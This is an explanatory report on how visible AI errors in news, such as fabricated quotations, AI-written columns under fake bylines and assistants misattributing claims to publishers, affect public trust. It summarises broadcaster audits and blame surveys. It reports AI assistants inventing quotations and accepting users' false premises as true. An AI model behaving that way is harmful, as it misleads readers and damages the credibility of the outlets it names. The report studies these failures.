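# How Visible AI Errors in News Affect Trust in Outlets, Journalism and AI

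## What counts as a visible AI error, and which kinds of trust it can affect

News organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise, translate and draft, and chatbots retell published articles to people who may never open the originals. Both uses lead to errors. An AI error is a false, invented or misattributed statement that an AI system put into material presented as news, such as a quotation nobody spoke or a claim credited to a newspaper that never made it. Researchers want to know how discovering these errors affects people's trust.

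On 14 April 2026, the New York Times published an article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, that included a fabricated quotation from Pierre Poilievre, leader of the opposition Conservatives. The quotation had him calling members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night and fight by-elections. The reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool that presented a summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation. The false words ran in print on page A7 and stayed on the website until 1 May, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy. The editors replaced them with words from a real speech, in which Poilievre had instead proposed letting voters petition to remove members who switch parties. In a note reprinted in *AI in journalism*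 (Tobitt, 2026), the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of such cases, the editors blamed the reporter, who "should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned."

A reader who learns of this could revise four separate judgements.

- Message credibility is how accurate and believable readers judge one particular story to be. Doubting the rest of the Carney article would be reasonable, since other lines in it could have come from the same tool.
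- Trust in the outlet is readers' willingness to rely on a named news organisation beyond the story in front of them. Here the case pulls both ways. The Times's own policy, which Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* quotes, requires editors to review work that involves generative AI, so readers have learned that a safeguard failed. They have also seen the paper correct itself in public.
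- Trust in journalism is readers' willingness to rely on news organisations in general. Someone might reason that if a paper with the Times's resources printed this, smaller papers must print worse.
- Trust in AI is readers' willingness to rely on AI systems, either one product or the whole class. The editors wrote only of "the AI tool", which leaves a disappointed reader with no particular product to avoid.

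These judgements can come apart. A subscriber may disbelieve the article, keep the subscription and stop using chatbots.

### Visible errors and three settings

An error is visible when readers notice it themselves or when someone tells them about it, so the same error can be visible to some readers and not to others. Someone who read page A7 in April and never went back to the web version may still believe the false quotation, and would then have no new reason to trust anyone less.

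Readers can also see that AI was used without seeing a false statement about the world. In July 2026 Marie Claire Australia published an article with a stray passage of chatbot text in the middle, and in August the Financial Times added a note to a professor's column because he had used AI to condense it (both listed by Tobitt). If such episodes reduce trust, they do so because readers dislike the use of AI or its concealment.

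AI errors reach readers in three settings, and the same false sentence can bear on different organisations in each.

In the newsroom setting, the outlet's own staff use an AI tool and publish its errors. The Poilievre quotation is one example. Others are much smaller. Columbia Journalism Review found that evening roundups the Sacramento Bee makes with an AI tool had mixed up the days of the week.

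In the assistant setting, the published report is sound but the AI's summary of it is wrong. An AI assistant is a chatbot or search feature that answers questions about the news by summarising published reports. Its user may see a newspaper's name beside a claim the newspaper never made, and can discover the mismatch only by opening the original or hearing about it from someone else. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences every year for its Digital News Report. In its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), only 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the sources. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that this group makes up 4% of all respondents across 27 markets. Those who do click are more likely than users of search or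 social media to say they want to verify the news, so some errors are discovered this way.

In the contributor setting, an outsider deceives the editors. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written opinion column under the name of an author who did not exist. Its opinion editor grew suspicious only when an invoice arrived in another name. This is a borderline AI error, because the clearest falsehood was the byline, which a person supplied. It still matters for trust, because readers count on editors to know who their writers are. This setting is also harder to separate from the newsroom's own use of AI when a real freelancer uses a chatbot without disclosing it.

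The setting matters most for spillover, which is a change the error causes in trust in something that did not make it. If an assistant garbles a sound article and readers trust the newspaper less, that is spillover. If the newspaper's own tool invents a quotation, the newspaper's loss of trust is direct, and spillover is any change in trust in its competitors or in AI products that had no part in the story. A question about trust in "the news in general" cannot cleanly separate direct loss from spillover, because the news includes the outlet at fault. Asking about other named outlets is a better test.

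### How researchers measure trust

*Going Beyond General Media Trust* (Tsfati, Strömbäck and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of trust as a relationship in which citizens, under uncertainty, expect dealing with the news media to bring them gains rather than losses. The uncertainty is essential to this definition. Most people cannot check a report from a foreign parliament, so they have to accept some risk of being wrong, as *The link between changing news use and trust* (Fletcher, Andı and colleagues) points out. That paper also distinguishes trust, which is the reader's subjective judgement, from trustworthiness. Trust can change even when an outlet's reliability does not. A newspaper that starts correcting its mistakes more openly, for example, may become more reliable but less trusted.

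The object of trust also needs to be defined carefully. Tsfati and colleagues list several levels: the news media in general, types of media such as television, single outlets, and coverage of single topics. They note that many people distrust the news in general but trust the outlets they normally use. Their own study measured Swedes' trust in coverage of ten topics, from immigration to health care, and found that trust by topic was distinct from general trust. By the same logic, an invented quotation in a political story might reduce trust in an outlet's political coverage but not in its health reporting, and a single question about trust in the outlet would not capture the difference.

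Researchers most often measure trust with rating scales. For message credibility, for instance, they can use the short scale from *Measuring message credibility*, on which people rate how well "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a story. The labels on such scales can be misleading. *Believing in Credibility Measures*, a review of 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018, found that most of them distinguish the credibility of the message, the source and the medium in theory but not in the scales they use. Two studies of "credibility" may therefore have measured different things, and the wording of the questions is a better guide to what was measured than the name of the variable.

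Researchers also ask about intentions, such as whether someone would read the outlet again or pay for it. These answers are simple to collect but can easily be wrong, because people misremember their habits and like to look sensible. The Reuters Institute gives the same warning about its own click-through figures.

Behaviour, such as visits, time on the site, new subscriptions and cancellations, is harder to fake than trust ratings in a survey, but it is not the same as trust either. Many people who tell surveys that they do not trust news on social media still get news there, because it is convenient and they are already on the site. Similarly, a reader who distrusts a newspaper may keep a subscription for the crossword. The best evidence would measure ratings and behaviour in the same people.

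### The starting levels in 2026

The 2026 Digital News Report is based on an online survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. On average, 37% said they trust most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the previous three years and the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets and by five percentage points or more in 19. In the United States it dropped five points to 25%. In Germany it held steady at 46%, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026).

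Trust in chatbots starts lower, with only 20% of people trusting the news they give, and only 6% in the United Kingdom. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though just 1% of people call AI their main source. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Since non-users vastly outnumber users, the 20% figure mostly reflects the impressions of people who don't regularly get news this way. A widely reported error could shape those impressions even if these people never received a wrong answer themselves.

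The survey gives little support for linking the fall in trust to the growing number of AI mistakes. Trust was already falling before generative AI was in wide use. Fletcher and colleagues analysed 667,001 survey responses from 46 countries between 2015 and 2023 and found a small overall decline. That period was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The decline was larger where television news use had fallen and social media news use had risen.

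This suggests a shift in the mix of sources, which can lower average trust even if nobody changes their mind about any source. Suppose people trust news on publishers' sites at 45% and news on social media at 22%, and answer the general question by averaging over what they use. If a tenth of their news use moves from the sites to social media, measured trust drops by 2.3 points. The Reuters Institute expects further falls for this reason. It also cites political instability, declining faith in institutions, and politicians' attacks on journalists. The steepest drops were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

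The fall in trust also does not fit the pattern that newsroom mistakes would be expected to produce. An error should first hurt the outlet that made it, yet in the five countries where general trust fell most, it fell much further than trust in any individual news brand. The decline does not obviously track chatbot use either, since trust fell sharply in the United States while chatbot use for news stayed flat there. AI may still have played some part. Concern about fake news online rose by at least four points in every Western European market, and the Reuters Institute names deepfakes and "AI slop" among the worries behind it. But people can worry about what circulates online without ever having caught an outlet in an AI error.

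### What experiments add, and how to read a small effect

A survey records what people think at one moment and which attitudes go together, but it cannot show which came first. Chatbot users may trust chatbots because they have found the answers useful, or they may have started using chatbots because they already trusted them. Some people may have stopped using chatbots after an AI error put them off. They would now count as non-users, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

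A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to read different versions of a story, for example one with a correction of an AI error and one without, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the version they read. Comparing a story containing an AI error with an error-free one shows how the error affects trust, but only a comparison with the same error made by a human shows whether AI makes the effect worse. Survey experiments are artificial, since everyone in the treated group sees the error, often at an outlet they do not read, and answers minutes later.

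A field experiment randomly assigns people to different conditions in their everyday lives. For example, an outlet might send a notice about AI mistakes to a randomly chosen half of its subscribers, then compare visits and cancellations between the two groups over the following months. This method can capture real habits and lasting effects, but it needs a willing publisher, and no serious publisher will deliberately print falsehoods to test how readers react. The results also come from one outlet's audience, who already trusted it enough to use it.

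Experimenters often report their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and the effect size is

effect = (average with the error − average without it) / standard deviation.

Suppose people rate their trust in an outlet from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An effect of −0.1 standard deviations is then a drop of 0.15 points, which is too small to notice in any one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the error would trust the outlet less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the error had no effect.

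A drop of 0.1 standard deviations matters more when it affects a whole population. If trust in news follows a bell curve, the worldwide fall from 40% to 37% in one year amounts to about 0.08 standard deviations, so an error that lowered everyone's trust by 0.1 would have a larger effect than that year's decline. Real errors reach far fewer people. If one in ten people saw the error and their trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations, the national figure would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. The annual survey would not detect that change, because its margin of error in a market of 2,000 respondents is about two points either way.

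Experiments can also miss a loss this small. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, so a finding of "no effect" is compatible with a loss twice the size of the one in this example. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers need nearly 1,600 people per group.

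## How AI errors get into the news and come to be noticed

An AI error changes someone's trust only at the end of a chain of events. A model makes the error, a journalist or an automatic process lets it through, and the outlet publishes it. Then somebody has to notice it, and others have to publicize it. At every stage some errors get no further, so the public hears about only a filtered sample of the errors that models make.

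### How the faults arise

A language model writes by predicting which words plausibly come next, so it can put quotation marks around a sentence it made up as easily as around one it copied, and the two look the same. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large test that the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation. Some quotations had no source at all, and others were close rewrites of real ones. A British trade union leader had said her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", but the assistant Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", which would not seem odd even to someone who had followed the dispute.

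Other errors occur when an assistant searches the web for articles to build an answer from and finds the wrong article or an old one. In late May 2025, after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had been elected, three of the four assistants in the EBU test still named Francis as pope. One of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. Another said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced over 70% of chatbot errors to retrieval. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always took the right answer from it.

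AI rewriting can also merge details that the original kept separate. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to make a new version of its own reporting on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from the US Congress. Setty (2026) reports in *Erroneous AI* that one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different accusers.

### Why journalists let them through

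The reporters behind the original Swalwell story reviewed the AI version before it ran and missed the mistake. Setty suggests that the tool had added to their work, since they now had to check machine copy for errors they would never have made themselves. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error also got through in The Daily Beast's trial of AI-written news summaries of about 150 words, despite the guardrails the outlet had set up.

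Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, studied this stage in a small university newsroom that they ran for 14 weeks. Five student journalists turned published articles into short TikTok videos using ReelFramer, a tool built on the language model GPT-4 that suggests characters, a premise and a script. The students could accept, regenerate or edit each suggestion. An editor reviewed the first version of each of the 26 videos. She counted an error as major if the student had to reshoot the whole video and as minor if reshooting part of it was enough.

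The tool introduced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones. The students accepted all of these and spoke the lines aloud on camera, so careless skimming can't be the whole explanation. When the editor asked why they had kept phrases such as "a comedy of wonders", the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool for four weeks did little better, with four of their six major errors coming from the AI. One of them performed a line about training railings and, when asked whether this was a local expression, answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

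The students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos (77%), and it accounted for 11 of the 15 major errors (73%), so these figures are no evidence that the tool did worse than the students would have done alone. The editor also attributed an error to the AI whenever the AI had drafted the passage, even if a student had since edited the script. Few of these were AI errors in the sense of false statements. The major ones were faults of tone, length or thin content, most often a script that sounded like an advertisement. Two of the minor ones concerned an unclear or missing fact.

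I think the more useful finding is that journalists, whose training teaches them to be critical, passed on text they could not defend. Wang and colleagues suspect that they treated the tool as the expert because making such videos was new to them. The journalists improved with feedback. Every student's first video needed major changes, while both professionals had made a video that needed no edits by their third attempt. The editor held back each video until she was satisfied, so readers saw none of the major errors, which a newsroom without that step would have published.

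### Quotations that nobody spoke

The New York Times reporter who missed the error in the Poilievre quotation had the means to check it. A Times spokesperson told the Canadian magazine The Walrus, whose article Unpublished carries, that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like transcribed quotes from it. Quotes that appear next to a link to the recording look as if somebody has already verified them.

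A reader called Iris caught the error within a day. On 15 April, Iris replied to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky that a search of Poilievre's March speeches had not turned up the line. The Times corrected the article 16 days later. Its spokesperson said the delay was because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly, and declined to say which AI tool was involved. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, adds that Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in the April speech that the article now quotes. The note was at the bottom of an old story, and it drew wider attention only after Michelle Cyca, a Canadian journalist, pointed it out on Bluesky and then wrote the article in The Walrus.

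Two months earlier, the technology site Ars Technica had made nearly the same mistake. It ran an article about a man named Shambaugh, who had blogged about a run-in with an AI agent, and attributed to him several sentences he never wrote. According to Techdirt, Shambaugh noticed this himself and pointed out that Ars Technica had not contacted him. Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* gives the reporter's account. One AI tool had refused to process the blog post, so the reporter, who was ill and in a hurry, pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why. This produced a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which ended up in the reporter's notes as quotations.

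Ars Technica withdrew the whole article, while the Times had replaced a paragraph. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. In both stories, the person who caught the error could compare the quotation with a public original. A fabricated remark from a private interview would have been much harder for an outsider to disprove.

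### Writers who did not exist

A mismatched invoice led Kevin Edwards, opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, to look again at a columnist who turned out to be invented. In the Mississippi Free Press article *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author*, he reports that the writer's social media links were dead, the portrait was AI-generated, and an editor elsewhere had already recognized the writer as fake. Edwards then checked other recent submissions and found a batch of AI-written columns under other false names, none of which he had published. "The mistake was mine," he told readers. The outlet replaced the column with a note and promised AI training for staff, tighter revision and more recruiting through local networks. Edwards decided against relying on AI detectors, which he considers unreliable.

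On 7 May 2025 (Roush, 2025, *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*), Wired published a feature under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online worlds such as Minecraft. When Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required, and asked for PayPal or a cheque, an editor ran the story through two AI detectors. Both rated it as probably human. Staff concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after they looked more closely at its details and corresponded further with the writer. "We made errors here," Wired said in a statement quoted by Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The piece had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

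After Wired's retraction in May, the other Blanchard articles stayed online until August. A pitch to Jacob Furedi, editor of the newsletter Dispatch, about a former mining town in Colorado named Gravemont led to their exposure. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* recounts that Furedi could not find the town, which does not exist, and alerted Press Gazette. Business Insider, SFGate and several smaller titles then took down their Blanchard pieces. Business Insider later searched its archive and removed 38 essays. Its editor-in-chief cited concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity", so it is unclear how many of the 38 came from a chatbot.

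Each success also made the next deception easier. A man who had turned down one of Blanchard's pitches told Press Gazette that he might have fallen for it if he had first seen her name in well-known publications.

### AI use without a known falsehood

The Australian news site Crikey removed four articles in March 2026, and Tobitt's account mentions no false statement in any of them. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, raised the issue when he complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of an article about ethical influence. The author, Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and to suggest headings and better phrasings, but not to write the piece. Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, explained the removal by citing guidelines that prohibit AI, and admitted that Crikey had failed to send them to Tarnawsky beforehand.

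A reader who sees four articles disappear could easily assume that they contained AI errors. By contrast, The Saturday Paper, whose publisher also bans AI-produced journalism, left an article by the same writer online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT.

### An alert with no editor

Apple's notification summary feature condenses a phone's incoming alerts and displays the result without any journalist seeing it. In December 2024, days after its British launch, it showed some iPhone users a summary under the BBC's name that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The same notification summarised two other BBC stories correctly, which probably made the false one more believable.

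BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that the broadcaster asked Apple to fix the problem and said that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". Apple declined to comment. About three weeks earlier, Apple's feature had apparently summarised a New York Times report about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". A journalist at the investigative site ProPublica noticed that error and posted a screenshot.

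The BBC was in a harder position than the Times or Wired because it had no faulty article to correct. It could complain and publish a story about the alert, but it had no way to reach the particular people who had seen the alert on their phones and believed it.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

The EBU test is valuable because a handful of screenshots cannot show how common such errors are. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the organisers did not choose them to provoke errors. Every prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted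 the blocks for the test.

Then 271 journalists at the broadcasters rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. An accuracy problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists rated over 3,000 answers, and the headline results are based on the 2,709 that responded to the shared questions.

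Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most frequent, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants differed a great deal:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue with quotations, among answers that had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
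| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Without Gemini, which raised the average, the share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

The 45% can include answers that are entirely true, because an answer with no source counts as having a significant sourcing issue. People often misreport it as the share of answers that were false. The accuracy figure of 20% is closer to the rate of AI errors, although some sourcing problems, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it never made, are AI errors too. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and they had no human-written answers to rate for comparison.

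A less prominent result may matter more for trust in outlets. The EBU checked whether inaccurate answers had cited the broadcaster's own reporting but reproduced it incorrectly. Adding the counts for the four assistants gives 288 such answers, roughly one in ten. The prompts encouraged the assistants to use those sources, so the share in ordinary use could well be lower.

The new round showed signs of improvement over a similar test the BBC ran on its own in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC tested, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers.

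The newer measurement, by Suzgun and colleagues, gives much better results for the assistants. Over 14 days in February 2026, they put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. They generated each day's questions from articles published that day by six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. On comparable earlier tests, the best systems had scored roughly 70 to 80%.

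These scores are inflated, partly because the questions are multiple choice, which lets a model recognise an answer it could not have produced. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17% on average. Another reason is that BBC articles are easy to find on the web. In Hindi the chatbots averaged 79%, against 89 to 91% in the other languages, partly because they relied on English-language sources that reported different details. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

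Models did worst on questions with a small false premise, such as one a user might introduce by misremembering a story. Models that scored between 88% and 96% on questions without a false premise scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most vulnerable model answered as if the invented fact were true 64% of the time. The user is especially unlikely to notice this kind of error because it agrees with what they already believed.

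The two studies' figures are not directly comparable. The EBU's journalists judged whole answers on several criteria, while Suzgun and colleagues scored only whether the assistant chose the right fact from five options, so a correct choice counted even if its citation was misleading. I think assistants have become considerably more accurate on plain facts, but it is unclear how much less often they misattribute claims to publishers. Both studies tested models that are no longer the newest, and the EBU's are well over a year old.

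### Which errors become visible

Most errors by AI assistants probably go unnoticed. When the Times misquotes Poilievre, every reader sees the same sentence, and only one person like Iris needs to check it. An assistant writes each answer for one person, who asked because they didn't know. The tone of the answer also gives little warning that it may be wrong. In the EBU test, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. When a Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In a US survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, about half of the people who get news from chatbots said they had seen information there that they believed was inaccurate, though some of it may have been true.

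Newsroom errors are more likely to be discovered, but how likely depends heavily on the type of error. Suppose outlets publish 1,000 AI errors in a year, of which 100 are invented quotations and 900 are small slips such as a wrong weekday. If someone catches and publicises 30% of the quotations and 1% of the slips, the public hears about 30 quotations and 9 slips. Invented quotations then make up 77% of the visible errors but 10% of the actual ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but any large difference in detection rates will make the types of error that are caught more often seem more common than they are.

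An audit at CNET, a technology news site, gave a rare view of errors that had gone unnoticed. The site had published 77 financial explainers written with an AI tool. After critics found factual errors in one, its editors audited all 77 and corrected 41, Tobitt reports. A few needed substantial correction, while others had transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Human editors had already worked on these published stories, but most of the faults had attracted no attention before the audit. The tool dates from 2022, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

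Whether an error comes to light also depends on who has a reason to speak. Cyca raises the possibility that a misquoted source may not want to challenge one of the world's biggest newspapers, and that journalists who hope to work there may not want to either. Outlets also have reasons to keep quiet. When someone noticed the faulty sentence in the Sacramento Bee's Swalwell article, the paper deleted the sentence without publishing a correction. An executive at its owner, McClatchy, told Setty that the staff had confirmed that the article was factual and that an editor had only found one attribution unclear. The Bee's readers would not have known about the error if Columbia Journalism Review had not looked into it.

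This selection affects what anyone can learn from public reactions to AI errors. Readers usually hear of an error together with an apology, a retraction or a critical article about the outlet, and may be reacting to any of these. The cases that reach them are also more serious than the typical error, so an experiment modelled on the Poilievre quotation may overstate how much a wrong weekday would reduce trust. Lists of known cases, such as Press Gazette's, will also tend to over-represent outlets that admit their errors. The Mississippi Free Press is on that list because its editor told readers about a fake author he had discovered himself.

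## Whom readers blame when an AI assistant misreports the news

When someone notices that an AI assistant got a story wrong, it is often unclear who is at fault. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, describes a case from the EBU test, in which 45% of answers had a significant problem. When journalists asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it cited a satirical segment on Radio France but linked to a YouTube video from the Telegraph. A user who discovered this could blame Google, which makes Gemini, or themselves for asking a chatbot. They could also blame Radio France or the Telegraph, although neither helped write the answer.

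Blame is a judgement about who is responsible for a past error, while trust is about whom to rely on in future. They usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A reader might blame Google entirely for an error and still feel uneasy the next time they see Radio France's name. Another might think a newspaper should police the use of its name and still believe everything it prints. Evidence about blame can therefore suggest where trust is at risk, but it can't show that anyone has lost trust.

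### The BBC and Ipsos study

The most direct evidence comes from a study by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which the BBC published on 22 October 2025, the same day as the EBU results. Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults, putting some questions to only part of the sample and timing some of the answers. The study also included six workshops, in which a total of 36 people looked at real AI summaries that contained errors.

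Pollsters time answers to separate gut reactions from opinions that people form on the spot. They count a quick "agree" as instinctive and treat a slow one as a possible sign of hesitation. Splitting the sample lets a survey ask more questions but makes each figure less precise. With 1,000 people answering, the margin of error rises from about two percentage points to about three.

Many participants started out with a good opinion of AI summaries. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate ones, rising to almost half of those under 35. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* gives 42% for all adults, which may come from a different question. Both figures are well above the 6% of people in the UK who told the Reuters Institute that they trust news from chatbots, perhaps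 because summarising a text sounds easier than reporting the news.

The study asked about responsibility in three ways, and the results look very different.

| Question | AI companies or technology | Government or regulators | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | AI providers 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Who is at fault for an error? | the technology 20%, AI providers 18% | – | 13% |
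| Should the news source be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news? (instinctive agreement) | – | – | 35% |

The three answers to the question about ensuring accuracy describe different duties. As Ponsford quotes them, AI providers should ensure accuracy and quality, the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name. People who chose regulators wanted rules and did not necessarily think that regulators had caused any errors. The 23% who chose news providers came closer to assigning blame, since the wording covered errors that AI summarisation had produced.

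News providers came last of the three on the question about fault, which is the closest to what most people mean by blame. If each person could give only one answer, 38% blamed the technology or the companies behind it, about three times the share who blamed news providers. The three figures add up to 51%, so at least 49% of people named none of the three.

Question format most likely explains why 35% held the source responsible on one question while only 13% found news providers at fault on another. The 35% were responding to a statement about the news source alone, and a person can agree that the source should answer for an error while thinking that the AI company should too. People also tend to agree with survey statements. The 35% is therefore better read as the share who think the outlet has some responsibility, and the 13% as the share who think of the outlet first when deciding who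 is at fault. This reading fits Security Management's account, in which people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible, but it does not support the stronger claim that readers blame newspapers instead of AI companies.

The difference matters because the BBC has a stake in the result. It has argued that publishers "should have control over whether and how their content is used", according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*, and it threatened Perplexity with legal action over unauthorised use of its reporting, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. If the public blames publishers for AI companies' mistakes, the case for that control becomes stronger. The BBC's stake is a reason to look at which figures get attention, though not to think that Ipsos counted the answers wrongly. Ponsford's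 article, for example, gives the 35% but not the 13%.

The answers depend heavily on the question. In April and May 2025, Ipsos asked 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 about the use of AI in media. In its report, *Generative AI and Audiences*, 63% looked to the government and independent regulators to govern this use, twice the 31% in the assistant study, yet people still held media brands directly responsible. This makes sense when a broadcaster chooses to use AI itself. People may apply the same view to assistants without considering that the broadcaster did not choose the assistant and cannot edit its answers.

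### Which errors count against the named source

Participants in the workshops blamed the tool for wrong dates, but they held errors that changed a story's meaning against the news source named in the summary.

This may be because the two kinds of error resemble familiar failures. A wrong date looks like a glitch, while a summary that exaggerates a claim or drops the other side of an argument looks like bias, which most people have often heard journalists accused of. Readers can then easily attribute the error to the newspaper instead of the software. The style of the answers may make this worse. The EBU's report, as Ponsford quotes it, describes responses from ChatGPT and Gemini that read like polished news articles, with the confident tone and phrasing of journalism.

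If the pattern holds more widely, the errors that harm outlets most are also the ones readers are least able to identify as AI errors. Anyone can check a date, but readers have to open the original article to spot a distortion. Just a quarter of ChatGPT users say they follow its links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*), and the rest will not find out that the original was sound.

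The workshops are weak evidence for such a general pattern, though. They averaged six people each, who talked in front of one another, so one confident speaker could have swayed a whole group. Participants also saw summaries chosen because they were faulty. The workshops can therefore show how people reason about an error they know about, but not how often people would reason that way at home, where most errors go unnoticed.

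A later Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, conducted for the publishers' trade body AOP, helps explain why readers blame the source named in an AI answer. Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports that more than 90% trusted an answer when they completely trusted the source it cited. Trust in the answer was around 25% when people felt neutral about the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Users seem to treat the publisher's name as a guarantee, so it is not surprising that some hold the publisher responsible when the answer is false.

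These figures show a correlation, and part of it may arise because trusting people give everything high ratings. AOP's members, like the BBC, also benefit from the conclusion that AI companies depend on them. Trusting a source can lead some readers to the original article but make checking seem unnecessary to others. In the survey, almost half of those who completely or somewhat trusted a source said they would click on at least one link. But 32% of those who completely trusted the sources said they would stop at the AI answer, nearly as many as the 35% among those who completely distrusted them.

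### Forecasts of lost trust

In the BBC and Ipsos study, 84% said that a factual error would have a major impact on their trust in the AI summary, not in the news outlet it named. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and it is hard to say that an error would matter little without sounding careless.

The study provides a partial check on the forecast. Trust shifted by 11 percentage points when people were told of errors in AI summaries. If 35% of people trusted AI summaries at first and 84% of them stopped after learning about the errors, the share who trust the summaries would fall by 29 points, well over twice the shift Ipsos measured.

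The comparison is rough. Hearing that AI summaries contain errors is milder than catching one in an answer about something you care about, and a "major impact" on trust could mean using summaries more carefully rather than giving them up. But the 11-point shift may overstate the lasting effect, because people answered while the errors were fresh in their minds and could probably guess the purpose of the questions. The shift is better evidence than the 84% because it reflects a change in answers rather than a prediction of one, but neither figure measures what people did afterward.

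### High expectations and low control

Theories of blame explain why people can judge a machine more harshly or more leniently than a person for the same error. One theory is that the difference comes from expectations. People often assume that a machine will perform the same way every time, an attitude psychologists call automation bias when it leads to overconfidence. They expect other people to make occasional mistakes, so they are more disappointed when a machine fails. Some then avoid the machine even where it does better than humans, which is known as algorithmic aversion.

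The other theory is the psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, according to which people blame someone less for a bad outcome that was beyond that person's control. A chatbot that only follows its programming seems to have little control, so users may blame it less. But they still want to know who could have prevented the failure, and may blame the programmers, the company that deployed the chatbot, or the user.

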